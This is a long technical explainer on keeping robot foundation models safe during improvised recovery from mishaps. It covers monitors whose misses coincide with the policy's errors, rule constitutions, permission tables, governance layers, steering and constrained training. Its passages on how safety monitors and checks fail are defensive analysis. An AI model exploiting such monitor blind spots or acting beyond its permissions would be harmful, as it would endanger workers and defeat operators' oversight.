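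Rules were harder still to follow when they involved images and physical limits. In one test, models had to point to suitable objects in an image while following a rule about their robot body, such as its maximum payload or the shape of its gripper. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The models date from September 2025, so these figures are a better guide to where the difficulty lies than to how large it is now.

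Some cases would remain hard even with a complete list of rules. A rescuer performing CPR presses hard on the chest and may break ribs. The same force on a healthy person who is asleep would be assault, but a force sensor would give the same reading in both cases. The cases differ in the purpose of the act, in what the person has agreed to or would want, and in what would happen otherwise, since the CPR patient would probably die without the compressions.

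Better perception would usually help a robot tell a collapsed person from a sleeping one, but a camera cannot show that the patient has refused resuscitation or that the scene is a training exercise with a volunteer. Similarly, a robot that pulls hard on a worker's sleeve may be freeing the sleeve from a conveyor or only retrieving a part caught in the cloth. An operator can supply some of the missing facts by telling the robot its task and what people have authorised. Where that is impractical, it is safer to keep such acts out of the robot's scope.

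### Recovery happens where the model and its monitor are weakest

Improvised recovery adds a difficulty to those that apply to robots in general, because it begins when the situation no longer matches the training data. Kim and colleagues describe how, in such situations, vision-language models and VLAs hallucinate, misjudge where things are and express confidence that does not match their accuracy. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise beyond the training distribution as a known limitation of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs on the robot itself.

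A monitor that learned from similar data is likely to struggle in the same scenes. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, which makes their errors coincide. This matters for how much protection a second check provides. Let $P(s)$ be how often situation $s$ occurs, $p_s$ the chance that the policy makes a harmful error in it, and $m_s$ the chance that the monitor misses the error. The rate of errors that get through is

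$$\sum_s P(s)\,p_s\,m_s$$

The kitting station handles 1,000 trays a day and has a mishap on 20 of them. The error and miss rates below are illustrative. On the 980 trays without a mishap, the policy makes a harmful error 0.1% of the time and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, so about one error gets through every 20 days. On the 20 trays with a mishap, the policy makes a harmful error 20% of the time and the monitor misses half of those, so two errors get through every day.

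An engineer who measured both rates across all trays and multiplied the averages would expect about two errors a week. The actual number is seven times higher, and nearly all the errors come from the mishaps.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The safeguards are most likely to fail together during a mishap, so a monitor's accuracy on ordinary runs is weak evidence of how useful it will be while the robot is recovering from one.

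It is hard to establish how far a given mishap lies outside the training data. Sinha and colleagues ask what "out of distribution" could even mean for a model trained on the internet. Not every monitor depends on the situation being familiar, however. A force sensor that reads 60 newtons is just as accurate when a washer has landed in an unusual place.

### Whether limits on force and speed are enough

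One objection to the whole argument is that simple sensors are reliable, so an operator who sets a robot's limits properly hardly needs to care which model is running. A torque limit in the robot's controller applies whether the policy is copying a demonstration or generating a new motion, and it works without any information about the robot's goal.

This is mostly right for action safety. Kim and colleagues agree that such mechanisms effectively prevent collisions and keep motion within physical limits, provided that somebody has defined the unsafe states in advance and the controller has an accurate enough model of how the robot moves. Cluttered, changing surroundings make both conditions harder to meet.

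The objection fails when the harm does not come from force, as when a robot gently places the washer in the wrong tray or hands a knife to a toddler.

Manipulation also poses a problem because it requires contact. Alt and colleagues argue that existing standards aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force, so most applications that need contact still require fences or similar equipment. They make the same point about self-driving cars, whose safety methods are much more mature but focus on avoiding collisions. A kitting robot has to touch things all day. A force limit low enough for every fragile part and sharp tool might leave it unable to seat a bracket, and a higher limit will permit some unwanted pushes.

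Two kinds of evidence would show how much the model matters. Operators could sort their records of injuries and damage by whether the robot was within its limits at the time. If nearly all the harm occurred outside them, better limits would solve most of the problem. A laboratory could also run several policies on the same station under identical limits, disturb them in the same ways, and compare the harm. If the policies caused equal harm, the objection would be close to correct.

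### How far language-model methods reach

Another objection is that robot safety is language-model safety with an actuator attached. On this view, general-purpose models already contain a great deal of knowledge about danger, so developers need only connect that knowledge to the robot. Good evidence supports this view.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that watches live video, plans a task in steps and passes each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The supervising model halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind (2026) also tests whether such a supervising model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

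Safety methods for language models can also help robots. Chen and colleagues adapted refusal training, which is standard for chatbots, by adding examples in which the robot received a hazardous instruction, approached the objects and then withdrew. On a real robot arm, the rate of completed hazardous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. In Jindal and colleagues' image test, models improved when they had more time to reason, and training on physical constraints produced models that outperformed every leading model tested.

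These methods do not cover improvised recovery, however. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the hazard was in the instruction, such as an order to put a phone on a cooktop. A robot that wedges a painted part into a slit is following a harmless instruction, so there is nothing to refuse. The same set of scenarios supplied both the training examples and the tests, so the results do not show how the policy would respond to a hazard that nobody had listed. Among the listed hazards, the failures that remained in simulation occurred mostly where the safe and hazardous tasks looked most alike.

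A supervising model could in principle catch a bad recovery as it happens, but only if it detected the hazard in time. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to check the policy. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test but none of the property hazards, a category that includes throwing away a wallet. Many improvised recoveries risk damaging property. The check also wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

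Timing is another weakness. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4% accuracy. The timing test did not measure emergency stopping, but if a stop came 0.96 seconds late, a gripper moving at half a metre per second would travel another 48 centimetres. Faster models could reduce the delay, but most of the smaller, quicker models that Jindal and colleagues tested were worse at judging danger.

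Penn Engineering's summary of *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that guardrails built for text have proved weaker when a language model controls a robot. Better models may well fix this, and they could also improve judgements about context, but they would not let the robot undo the damage after a part breaks.

Chen and colleagues' paired tasks could settle much of the question if the instruction were harmless in both versions and the likely recovery from a mishap were acceptable in one but forbidden in the other. For example, the robot might wedge against bare steel in one version and painted trim in the other. The test would have to use a real robot and hazards left out of the training. If refusal training or a supervising model blocked the forbidden recoveries as effectively as it blocked hazardous instructions, decision safety for robots would look much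 more like an extension of language-model safety.

### When improvisation prevents harm

The last objection is that improvised recoveries make robots safer. Generalist argues that experience of the physical world allows a machine to "recover from the unexpected (before it gets much worse)", without a person guiding each step to avoid irreversible failures. A robot that regains its grip on a slipping part may keep it from falling into a machine and spare somebody from reaching into the station to clear a jam. Stopping is not always safe either, since a robot that freezes while carrying a hot pan is still holding it.

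The argument is sound when a small problem would otherwise grow and the recovery is gentle, but it is much weaker when the original mishap was trivial. Recovering a dropped washer prevents almost no harm, while a quick grab for it near the worker's hand risks an injury far worse than losing the washer. Training a policy to finish the task does not by itself make it weigh these harms as the operator would.

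High success rates don't show whether a robot should improvise a recovery, because they don't show what would have happened if it had stopped. A fair test would disturb the same task many times and randomly assign each trial to one of three responses: the robot recovers in any way it can, backs off and retries in a way a person has demonstrated, or stops and calls a person. The testers would record damage, peak force, distance from people and how often somebody had to reach in.

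Letting a robot improvise its recoveries freely would probably improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others, which is a reason to sort recoveries by kind, as at the kitting station, rather than permit or ban all improvisation.

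## Deciding what the robot may and may not do

The tester's catalogue from the kitting station sorts improvised movements into wanted, tolerable and forbidden, but it does not yet control what the robot does. To enforce it, the operator has to define the forbidden movements in terms that some component can check, choose that component, and decide what happens when a check fails. The operator can list what the robot may do, give a model rules in ordinary language, or install a software layer that accepts or refuses each request to act. Most stations will need more than one of these.

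### Lists of skills, objects, tools and zones

A robot that improvises needs a list of what it may do, with everything else forbidden. The trials at the kitting station were still revealing new kinds of behaviour, and a list of forbidden behaviours would have allowed each new one.

Wedging is tolerable for the washer but not for the trim, so each entry must specify the movement, the object, the hand or tool, the zone and the force. Five kinds of movement, four parts, two hands and three zones give 120 combinations before force is counted. Nobody will review them all, so in practice the operator permits a few and leaves the rest forbidden.

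Some entries are much easier to enforce than others. The arm's joint positions show whether the gripper is inside a zone, without any camera or model. Identifying the part in the gripper takes a camera or a reliable record of which bin the gripper last visited. Telling wedging from ordinary placing takes force readings and some judgement. Restating a ban on a movement as a ban on a place therefore makes it easier to enforce. For example, "Do not wedge the trim" can become "the gripper may not enter the fixture zone during the trim step". Alternatively, the engineer can put a cover over the slit.

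The operator's list also has to stay within what the model's supplier allows. For example, Google DeepMind covers acceptable use in the model card for ER 2, its supervising model for robots.

### Rules in ordinary language

Written rules can cover situations that lists of zones leave out. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a robot constitution. The constitution goes at the start of a vision-language model's prompt, and the model checks whether following an instruction would break a rule in the scene the camera shows.

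The team generated most of its rules from images. It started with ordinary images from robots and people wearing cameras. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

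Two further steps turn thousands of rules into a constitution. The merging step keeps a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. In the amending step, a model invents a situation where a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version allows for minimising harm.

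Amendments fix such mistakes but leave more to the model's judgement. A factory will often prefer a rule like "Do not exit the fenced area", which Sermanet and colleagues expect to hold even when something has corrupted the model's sense of good and bad. They do not recommend one constitution for everyone. A factory may want its robots to freeze when people are near, while a hospital may need them to keep working.

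Longer constitutions tended to do better on the team's benchmark, but the best one was about 298,000 characters long, which is slow for a robot to process and hard for a person to review. In normal use, it raised agreement with human judgements only from 83.6% to 87.7%.

In a live demonstration, language helped the model take context into account. It allowed a knife to be used on a banana but refused the same instruction when a hand lay on the chopping board. On another occasion, it misapplied a rule protecting fragile items and refused to cut the banana. People also find it hard to interpret written rules consistently, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary changes to a scene reversed about one in five of a constitution-guided planner's refusals, most often where the hazard arose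 only from the combination of instruction and scene.

### Turning sentences into checks

An operator can write a rule in ordinary language and have software translate it into a precise form and enforce it. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) translate laboratory safety rules into a fixed format that a program can check while the robot works. They expanded 203 rules into 812 annotated examples for this purpose. The system in *From Words to Safety* (2025) fits a person's instruction into a template, finds the 3D locations of the objects and regions mentioned, and changes the robot's path only as much as needed to comply.

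The method in *SENTINEL* (2025) translates constraints such as "do not use the microwave" into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. It then checks the robot's plan and its simulated movements against the formulas. For the kitting station, one formula might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{holding}(\text{trim}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{in}(\text{gripper},\ \text{fixture zone})\big)$$

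where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "if, then" and $\neg$ means "not".

A rule written in one sentence usually needs several formulas. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes mapping one legal conclusion to many constraints on a robot's motion. "Do not damage painted parts" would need the formula above, a limit on grip force, a ban on sliding the trim across the table, and probably more. Someone who knows the parts should review the translation, because the software will enforce a wrong formula as strictly as a right one.

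### A layer that admits or refuses each request

The runtime governance layer that Qin and colleagues propose sits between the model that plans and the software that moves the robot. The planner can only ask for a skill, and the layer decides whether the skill may run now. Every skill comes with a manifest, a short description that a program can read. Adapted from their example for grasping, the manifest for seating a bracket might be:

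```
name: seat_bracket
inputs: [bracket_id, slot]
preconditions: [bracket_in_hand, tray_present]
postconditions: [bracket_in_slot]
permissions: [manipulation]
risk: medium
rollback: release_and_retract
env_profile: [sim, real_requires_guard]
```

When the planner asks to seat a bracket, six components handle the request:

1. Capability admission checks that the skill is registered for this environment and that the planner has the necessary permissions. It accepts the request, rejects it, defers it or refers it to a person.
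2. The policy guard checks the details, such as the slot, speed, force and number of retries. It can allow or deny the request, refer it to a person, or modify it, for example by lowering the speed because a worker shares the space.
3. The execution watcher follows the movement and raises an alarm if the force is too high, a person comes close or the robot exceeds its retries.
4. The recovery manager decides what happens after a failure. It may allow a limited number of retries, start a dedicated recovery skill, return the robot to an earlier safe state or call a person.
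5. The human override lets a person approve an action beforehand, interrupt it or take control, depending on how the operator has configured it.
6. The audit log records the request, every decision about it, the movement and the outcome.

The operator also selects an environment profile, which changes the rules but not the planner. The layer may allow a grasp unaltered in simulation but reduce its force and speed near people.

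Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base, using six skills and four profiles. About half the trials contained an unauthorised request. In the others, the researchers introduced a violation during the movement, such as excessive speed. They also tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp.

| | No checks | Checks before the start only | Checks inside each skill | Full layer |
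|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests blocked | 0% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during movement | 0% | 0% | 35.1% | 61.3% |
| Successful recoveries | 33.4% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 91.4% |

The layer missed 19 of 499 unauthorised requests and refused none of the 501 legitimate ones. The researchers attribute the lack of false refusals to the clear boundaries in their simulation and expect some on real robots. The checks before each action were fast enough, taking under two microseconds in almost every case. Message passing on a real robot would typically add a few hundred microseconds.

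The 61.3% detection rate largely reflects the researchers' settings, not the performance of any sensor. They set the probability that the simulated watcher would detect a violation in each profile, and it was as low as 0.3 in the most relaxed one. The watcher missed 38.7% of violations, but unsafe movement continued in only 22.2% of cases, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The watcher detected only 24.2% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people only in the shared-space profile. If an operator left the kitting station set to a testing profile, the watcher would not check for people, and no fault would be visible.

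With the human override in place, no unapproved high-risk request went ahead, compared with 34.2% without it. However, the approvals were random signals, so the experiment did not test whether a busy supervisor would make good decisions. The results show that the layer's logic works when it receives correct information, but not whether a real station can supply that information.

Permissions also need to be tied to a version of the skill. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, warn that a new version may need wider permissions than the one it replaces. In their simulation, automatic replacement led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases by the sixth round of upgrades. When each version had to pass checks first, there were no unsafe activations, but task success was 67.4%, compared with 72.9% under automatic replacement.

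### When the policy has no skills to approve

A VLA like π0.7 outputs target positions and never requests a named skill such as "regrasp" or "wedge". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their layer may not fit such end-to-end policies. They suggest either restricting the movements directly, for example with speed and workspace limits, or placing a planner above the policy and requiring approval for the planner's requests.

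Developers already favour layered designs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining the vision-language-action (VLA) model with a reasoning model that identifies hazards in context and separate low-level controllers to handle collisions and force. Sinha and colleagues see the appeal of such layers but warn that mismatches between them can cause unsafe behaviour that no layer would produce alone. For instance, a planner might mark the washer step as finished and move on to the bracket while the VLA is still working to free the washer.

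Approving the planner's requests also misses most improvised recovery, which happens within a request the layer has already approved. Once the layer approves "put the washer in the tray", the VLA may drop the washer, wedge it into a slit and regrasp it without further approval. The operator therefore has to write permissions in terms that something outside the policy can observe, such as which arm is moving, where the gripper is, how hard it presses and how often it has closed.

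### A permission table for the kitting station

The table below uses three force classes. "None" means no deliberate contact, "light" means a force that the most fragile part at the station can withstand, and "working" means enough force to seat a bracket. Engineers still have to measure the force values for these classes. The process engineer is responsible for the task, and the safety lead is responsible for the station's risk assessment.

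| Behaviour | Permission | Force class | What the station checks | Who may widen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrasping a part | Yes, up to three tries in the robot's own area | Light | Gripper position and number of closures | Process engineer |
| Using the other hand | Yes, if it is empty and stays on the robot's side | Light | Position of both arms, opening of both grippers | Process engineer |
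| Bracing a part against a fixture | Steel washer only | Working | Current step, fixture zone, force | Process engineer, after trials on scrap parts |
| Moving a neighbouring station's parts | No; stop and call a person | None | Boundary between the stations | Supervisors of both stations |
| Picking up a tool | No; stop and call a person | None | Gripper stays out of the tool area | Safety lead, one named tool at a time |
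| Touching a person | Never deliberately | None | Presence sensors and contact force | Safety lead, only after a new risk assessment |

Anything missing from the table is forbidden. Anyone at the station may stop the robot or narrow a permission, but only the people in the last column may widen a permission. A shift leader who adds a demonstration to the memory of a model like GEN-1.5 is in effect widening permissions, so the process engineer should approve the demonstration first.

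The row on touching a person covers only deliberate contact. Accidental bumps during permitted movements need a separate force limit.

### Rules that miss the case they were written for

Keeping the gripper in its zone protects a neighbouring station's parts only while they stay on their own side. If an identical bracket slides across the boundary, the gripper can pick it up without leaving its zone. A written rule against taking the neighbour's parts would still cover this case, but the robot could follow it only if it recognised whose bracket it was. If the camera identifies 90% of stray brackets, and the supervising model applies the rule correctly to 95% of those, the robot will follow the rule in 85.5% of cases, however well it is worded. Putting a coloured tag on the neighbouring station's parts would help more than rewriting the rule.

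People can also misuse a robot through skills it is permitted to use. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from a user testing whether a robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request, to an attacker using it as a weapon. At the kitting station, someone under pressure to reduce the scrap count could tell the robot to put rejected washers back in the bin. Picking up a washer and setting it down are both permitted, the force is light, and the instruction sounds like a request to tidy up.

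Permissions can restrict where a robot may release an object as well as which skills it may use. If the gripper may open over the tray but never over a stock bin, the robot cannot return rejected parts to stock, whether a person tells it to or it starts sorting leftovers by itself. Enforcing this rule requires only the positions of the gripper and the bins.

### What a narrow scope costs

The same restriction prevents the robot from putting back a second washer it picked up by mistake, so it has to stop and call somebody. A station that has 20 mishaps a day and forbids every recovery makes 20 such calls, many of which bring a worker's hands into the robot's area. Sinha and colleagues warn that overly cautious requests for help can overwhelm human operators. People who receive too many may also start approving them without looking.

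Where only property is at risk, the operator can compare the costs. Let $s$ be the chance that a recovery works, $C$ the cost of calling a person, $q$ the chance that the recovery damages something and $H$ the cost of that damage. Permitting the recovery makes sense if

$$q\,H < s\,C$$

Suppose a call costs €3 and wedging works 80% of the time, so that each attempt saves €2.40 on average. A washer costs ten cents, so even frequent damage to it would not matter. If a trim piece costs €60 and wedging scratches one in ten, the expected damage is €6 per attempt and the ban should stay. Lifting the ban would save money only if fewer than 4% of attempts caused a scratch. Twenty trials without a scratch would not be enough to show that, because even at a true rate of 4% there is a 44% chance of seeing none. This comparison should not be used for injuries, which belong in the risk assessment.

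Widening a robot's scope also makes it harder to safeguard. Sinha and colleagues point out that automatic safeguards may need to interpret as broad a range of situations as the robot they protect. A kitting station with a short list of permissions can rely largely on zones, counters and force readings, whereas a household robot with few restrictions needs a monitor that can recognize hazards involving hot pans, medicines and toddlers.

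It is therefore sensible to start with a narrow table of permissions and widen it one row at a time. Qin and colleagues suggest using the audit log to refine policies and relaxing them in stages as confidence grows. At the kitting station, the log should record what the worker did after each call. If workers usually resolve a call by making a movement the robot is not allowed to make, such as returning an extra good washer to its bin, the process engineer has a reason to test that recovery and perhaps permit it for that part alone.

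## Steering the model towards the wanted behaviour

The permission table at the kitting station forbids the robot to wedge a painted trim piece into the slit, but the ban does not change which actions the policy selects. If the policy selects this one whenever the robot loses its grip on the trim, something else has to stop the robot every time, and then a worker has to clear the station. A robot whose policy usually has it set the part down and regrasp it would seldom need to be stopped.

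Developers can shape this tendency through the prompt, the training data, the network's internal activations or a penalty during training. Much of this work concerns steerability, which is how reliably a policy changes its behaviour when someone tells it what to do or how to do it.

### Describing the manner as well as the goal

A prompt for π0.7 can specify both a task, such as "Put the washer in the tray", and how the robot should do it. The prompt can also include the current subtask, images of how the scene should soon look, and labels describing how the run should go. The speed label gives the length of the whole run in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. The quality label is a score from 1 to 5, and the mistake label is true or false. For peeling vegetables, the prompt might specify a run of 8,000 steps, quality 5 and no mistakes.

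Ai and colleagues need these labels because they train on a lot of poor material, including failed runs, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models. A policy trained on this material without labels tends to blend good and bad ways of doing the task. Labels let it learn which movements belong to a good run, and the operator can then ask for one. In their tests, the team always requested quality 5 and no mistakes, and set the run length so that only about 15% of that task's recordings were shorter.

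The team leaves out parts of the prompt at random during training, so the model also works without them. This makes it possible to strengthen the labels' effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step of generating a movement, the model computes a direction $g_C$ with the full prompt and a direction $g_0$ without the labels, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$g = g_C + \beta\,(g_C - g_0)$$

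Ai and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2.

On laundry folding, espresso making and box building, π0.7 clearly outperformed a version without the labels, mostly in successes per hour. The team also trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of its laundry recordings. Adding the worse recordings kept improving performance when the models had labels, but could reduce it when they didn't.

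The images come from a separate image-generating model, which draws what the cameras should see at the end of the subtask. It supplies a new set when the subtask changes or after four seconds. The images help most when an instruction conflicts with patterns in the training data. The team's recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way, and π0.7 needed the images to move food from the microwave to the fridge. At the kitting station, an image could show how the trim should lie in its slot but not how to get it there, so a robot that wedged the part on the way could still match the image.

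People can also coach the robot through a task. When the team asked π0.7 in one sentence to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it managed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. The team then trained a higher-level model on those instructions, and the robot performed about as well without a coach as with one. A process engineer might use coaching to teach the robot a preferred way to recover from a mishap, although the experiments covered new tasks and not mishaps.

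For capability governance, the main weakness of the labels is that none of them describes force or how fast the hand moves. "Mistake" covers errors such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask, so a wedge that succeeds but scratches the paint could count as a run without mistakes. The speed label describes the whole run, and a long run may come from a slow, careful arm or from a fast one that dropped the part twice. A developer who had force recordings could add a label for peak force in the same way, but someone would have to test whether the policy followed it.

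The prompt also leaves many choices to the model. π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the team had no folding data. Without being asked to, it grasped the cloth from straight above, an improvement on the tilted grasp that people had often used when recording demonstrations on a smaller robot. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as expert operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

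Prompting is the method to try first if the model supports it, because changing a prompt takes seconds and needs no training. It works best for choosing among ways of moving that the model has learned well. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### Commands at several levels of detail

A prompt can steer a policy only if it uses terms the policy has learned. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) expanded this vocabulary by relabelling an existing collection of robot recordings. Their software located the objects, traced the gripper's path across the image and split each recording into subtasks. A language model then described each subtask in several styles, turning 38,000 ordinary task labels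 into nearly two million commands.

| Style of command | Example | Where it worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" | Familiar parts of a task |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" | Familiar parts of a task |
| Motion | "Move left" | Tasks that depend on spatial relations |
| Gripper path | Move from one image point to another | Objects the policy cannot identify by name |
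| Point | Grasp at an image point | Objects the policy cannot identify by name |

Another style combines these, as in "move left from this point to the carrot". To find out how much the policy could do with good commands, the researchers had a person watch the robot and change the command when necessary, at most once every two seconds. When the person could use any style, the robot completed almost every test task. When the person could use only one, motion commands worked best overall, though no single style was best in every case.

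This lets a supervisor choose the recovery instead of leaving the policy to improvise one. In another experiment, a general-purpose vision-language model took the person's place. When the robot reached for a vegetable instead of a hammer, the model issued a command to move right and up to the hammer's handle. A version that could issue only subtasks might detect the same error but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot repeated the mistake. At the kitting station, a supervisor could tell the robot to lift the trim, lower it at a chosen point and grasp it again.

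When told to "move left", the robot moves left towards an object rather than simply to the left. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues consider this useful because the policy keeps to reasonable movements. It would be a serious flaw when ordering the robot to retreat, since "move back" could send the gripper to the bin that a worker is refilling. These commands are suitable for correcting slow mishaps under supervision, such as a part lying in the wrong place. Getting the arm away from a person requires a controller that moves it in the stated direction regardless of nearby objects.

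### Training on descriptions of the process

In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues wrote much longer instructions for existing recordings. The new instructions cover ten aspects of a movement, including which arm acts, where it touches the object, what path it follows, and how it fails and recovers. A model drafted the instructions and people corrected them. Across 47,159 recordings, the average instruction grew from 9 words to 97.

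The team then trained policies on different mixtures of short and long instructions. It tested them on a real two-armed robot, using pairs of instructions that differed in one detail while the scene stayed almost the same. The scores below are out of 100 and include credit for partly completed tasks.

| Detail in the instruction | Short instructions only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 22 | 40 |
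| Pose of the object | 24 | 47 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 |

The mixture of short and long instructions also reduced instruction violations from 34% to 12%. It did better than long instructions alone, which the researchers attribute to short instructions conveying the goal and long ones conveying how to carry it out. Ordinary performance also improved, with success rising from 71.8% to 86.8% in the easier of two simulated test sets.

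The last row of the table is the most worrying for the kitting station, because the permission table restricts when the robot may use its other hand, and the training barely helped with the choice of arm. The robot did even worse with a combination it had not seen in training, scoring 10 when instructed to use the left hand to place an object in the right-hand bowl.

The descriptions include failures and retries, but none of the paired tests varied an instruction about how to recover, so it is unclear whether a sentence such as "if the grasp fails, set the part down" would change what the robot does. Hu, Huang and colleagues call for feasibility and safety checks alongside detailed instructions. Their method is worth the labelling effort when a developer is retraining the policy anyway and the operator cares which side, grip or direction the robot uses.

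### Changing the instruction in mid-task

A policy may follow every instruction given before it starts moving and still fail to follow a new one given partway through a task. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three VLAs that each completed over 90% of the tasks in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark. When the researchers changed the instruction at various moments during a task, the three policies completed the new task 25%, 30% and 40% of the time.

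They trace the problem to the training data, where each recording keeps the same instruction from beginning to end. Once the gripper is close to the oven door, the image alone is enough to predict the next movement, so the policy learns to ignore the instruction.

To find the situations where this happens, the researchers use conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction $L$ affects the movement $A$ in a given situation $s$:

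$$I(A;L \mid S=s) = H(A \mid S=s) - H(A \mid S=s, L)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's movements are. The first term is the entropy across all instructions, and the second is the entropy when the instruction is known. If the instruction has no effect on the movements, the terms are equal and the result is zero. If two equally likely instructions lead to completely different movements, the result is one bit.

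A developer can estimate this by sampling movements, without running each task to the end. Across policies and training methods, the estimate correlated with measured steerability at 0.74. A high value is necessary for steerability but not sufficient, since a policy may react to the new instruction and still fail to carry it out.

*ReSteer* then generates training data for the situations with low values. For each one, it searches the recordings of the new task for a similar moment, such as one where the robot is also carrying an object, and connects the two with a short, straight movement. The policy continues from there under the new instruction, and the researchers train it on the runs where it switches tasks successfully.

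Steerability rose by 11 percentage points in 18,000 simulated runs. On a real arm in a mock kitchen, the success rate for switching between tasks rose from 33% with ordinary fine-tuning to 73%, while success on single tasks fell from 90% to 85%. The simulated gain is much smaller but better established, because the real-world test covered only four tasks and a few switches between them.

The measurement may be as useful to an operator as the training. If it is close to zero whenever the gripper holds a trim piece above the slit, a worker who calls out "put it down" at that moment will probably have no effect, and it is better for the operator to learn this before installation. The published tests switched instructions during familiar tasks that were going normally, so a tester would need to repeat the measurement after a slip or a jam.

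A policy that obeys every new instruction can be dangerous too. Chen, Tian and colleagues give the example of releasing an object above a fragile surface. They suggest that a robot should be able to switch to a new instruction, postpone the switch or ask the user about it. Their method suits robots that people will redirect mid-task, but it does not make a spoken instruction work as an emergency stop.

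### Changing the network's internal activations

It is also possible to steer a policy without changing its instructions or its training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method that alters the network's internal activations while the robot runs. The researchers relate parts of these activations to words in the model's vocabulary, which reveals directions that correspond to ideas such as speed. They then check that changing such a direction changes the robot's actions. In its simplest form, activation steering adds a multiple of the chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$:

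$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

This needs no fine-tuning or reward and takes effect immediately. An operator could try using it to slow a robot when a person comes near, but $\alpha$ is not a speed in metres per second, and the same value may slow one movement and distort another.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested steering on a real robot arm, controlled by π0.5, as it reached for coloured chips. The tests kept $\alpha$ within a restricted range because badly tuned changes can cause large movements that endanger people nearby. Suppressing some features moved the gripper away from the chips named in the prompt, but the effect depended on the layer and the strength. The paper leaves reliable control and safe limits to future work.

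Feedback may help. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces the fixed steering strength with a controller that adjusts it as the robot moves. With the paper's best controller, the robot completed 76% of tasks while the researchers steered its speed and 74% while they steered its height.

Another method, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), pushes activations towards those of successful runs. In some runs that still failed, the activations returned fully to the pattern of an ordinary failure. If this is common, the steering may be weakest when the robot needs to recover.

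For now, activation steering is better suited to the laboratory than to a station with people nearby. A developer could use it to find which internal features drive an unwanted movement, then correct the movement through training.

### Training with a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning builds caution into the policy's weights. The developer defines a reward for completing the task and a separate cost for causing harm. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $b$:

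$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $J_r$ for the expected total reward of a run and $J_c$ for its expected total cost. A standard way to solve such a problem is to combine both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_r(\theta) + \lambda\,(J_c(\theta) - b)\big]$$

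The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for harm. If the average cost is above the limit, training raises $\lambda$, and the policy has more to gain from caution. If the cost is below the limit, training lowers $\lambda$, and the reward counts for more. The developer therefore sets an acceptable level of cost instead of guessing the right penalty.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this method to a robot in simulated homes. It counted five kinds of unsafe event: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, disturbing fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation counted as 1. The paper compared the result with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve only task success.

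| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The cost fell by 84% on average without a drop in the success rate. The adjustable penalty contributed to this, since no fixed penalty that met the same cost limit achieved as high a success rate.

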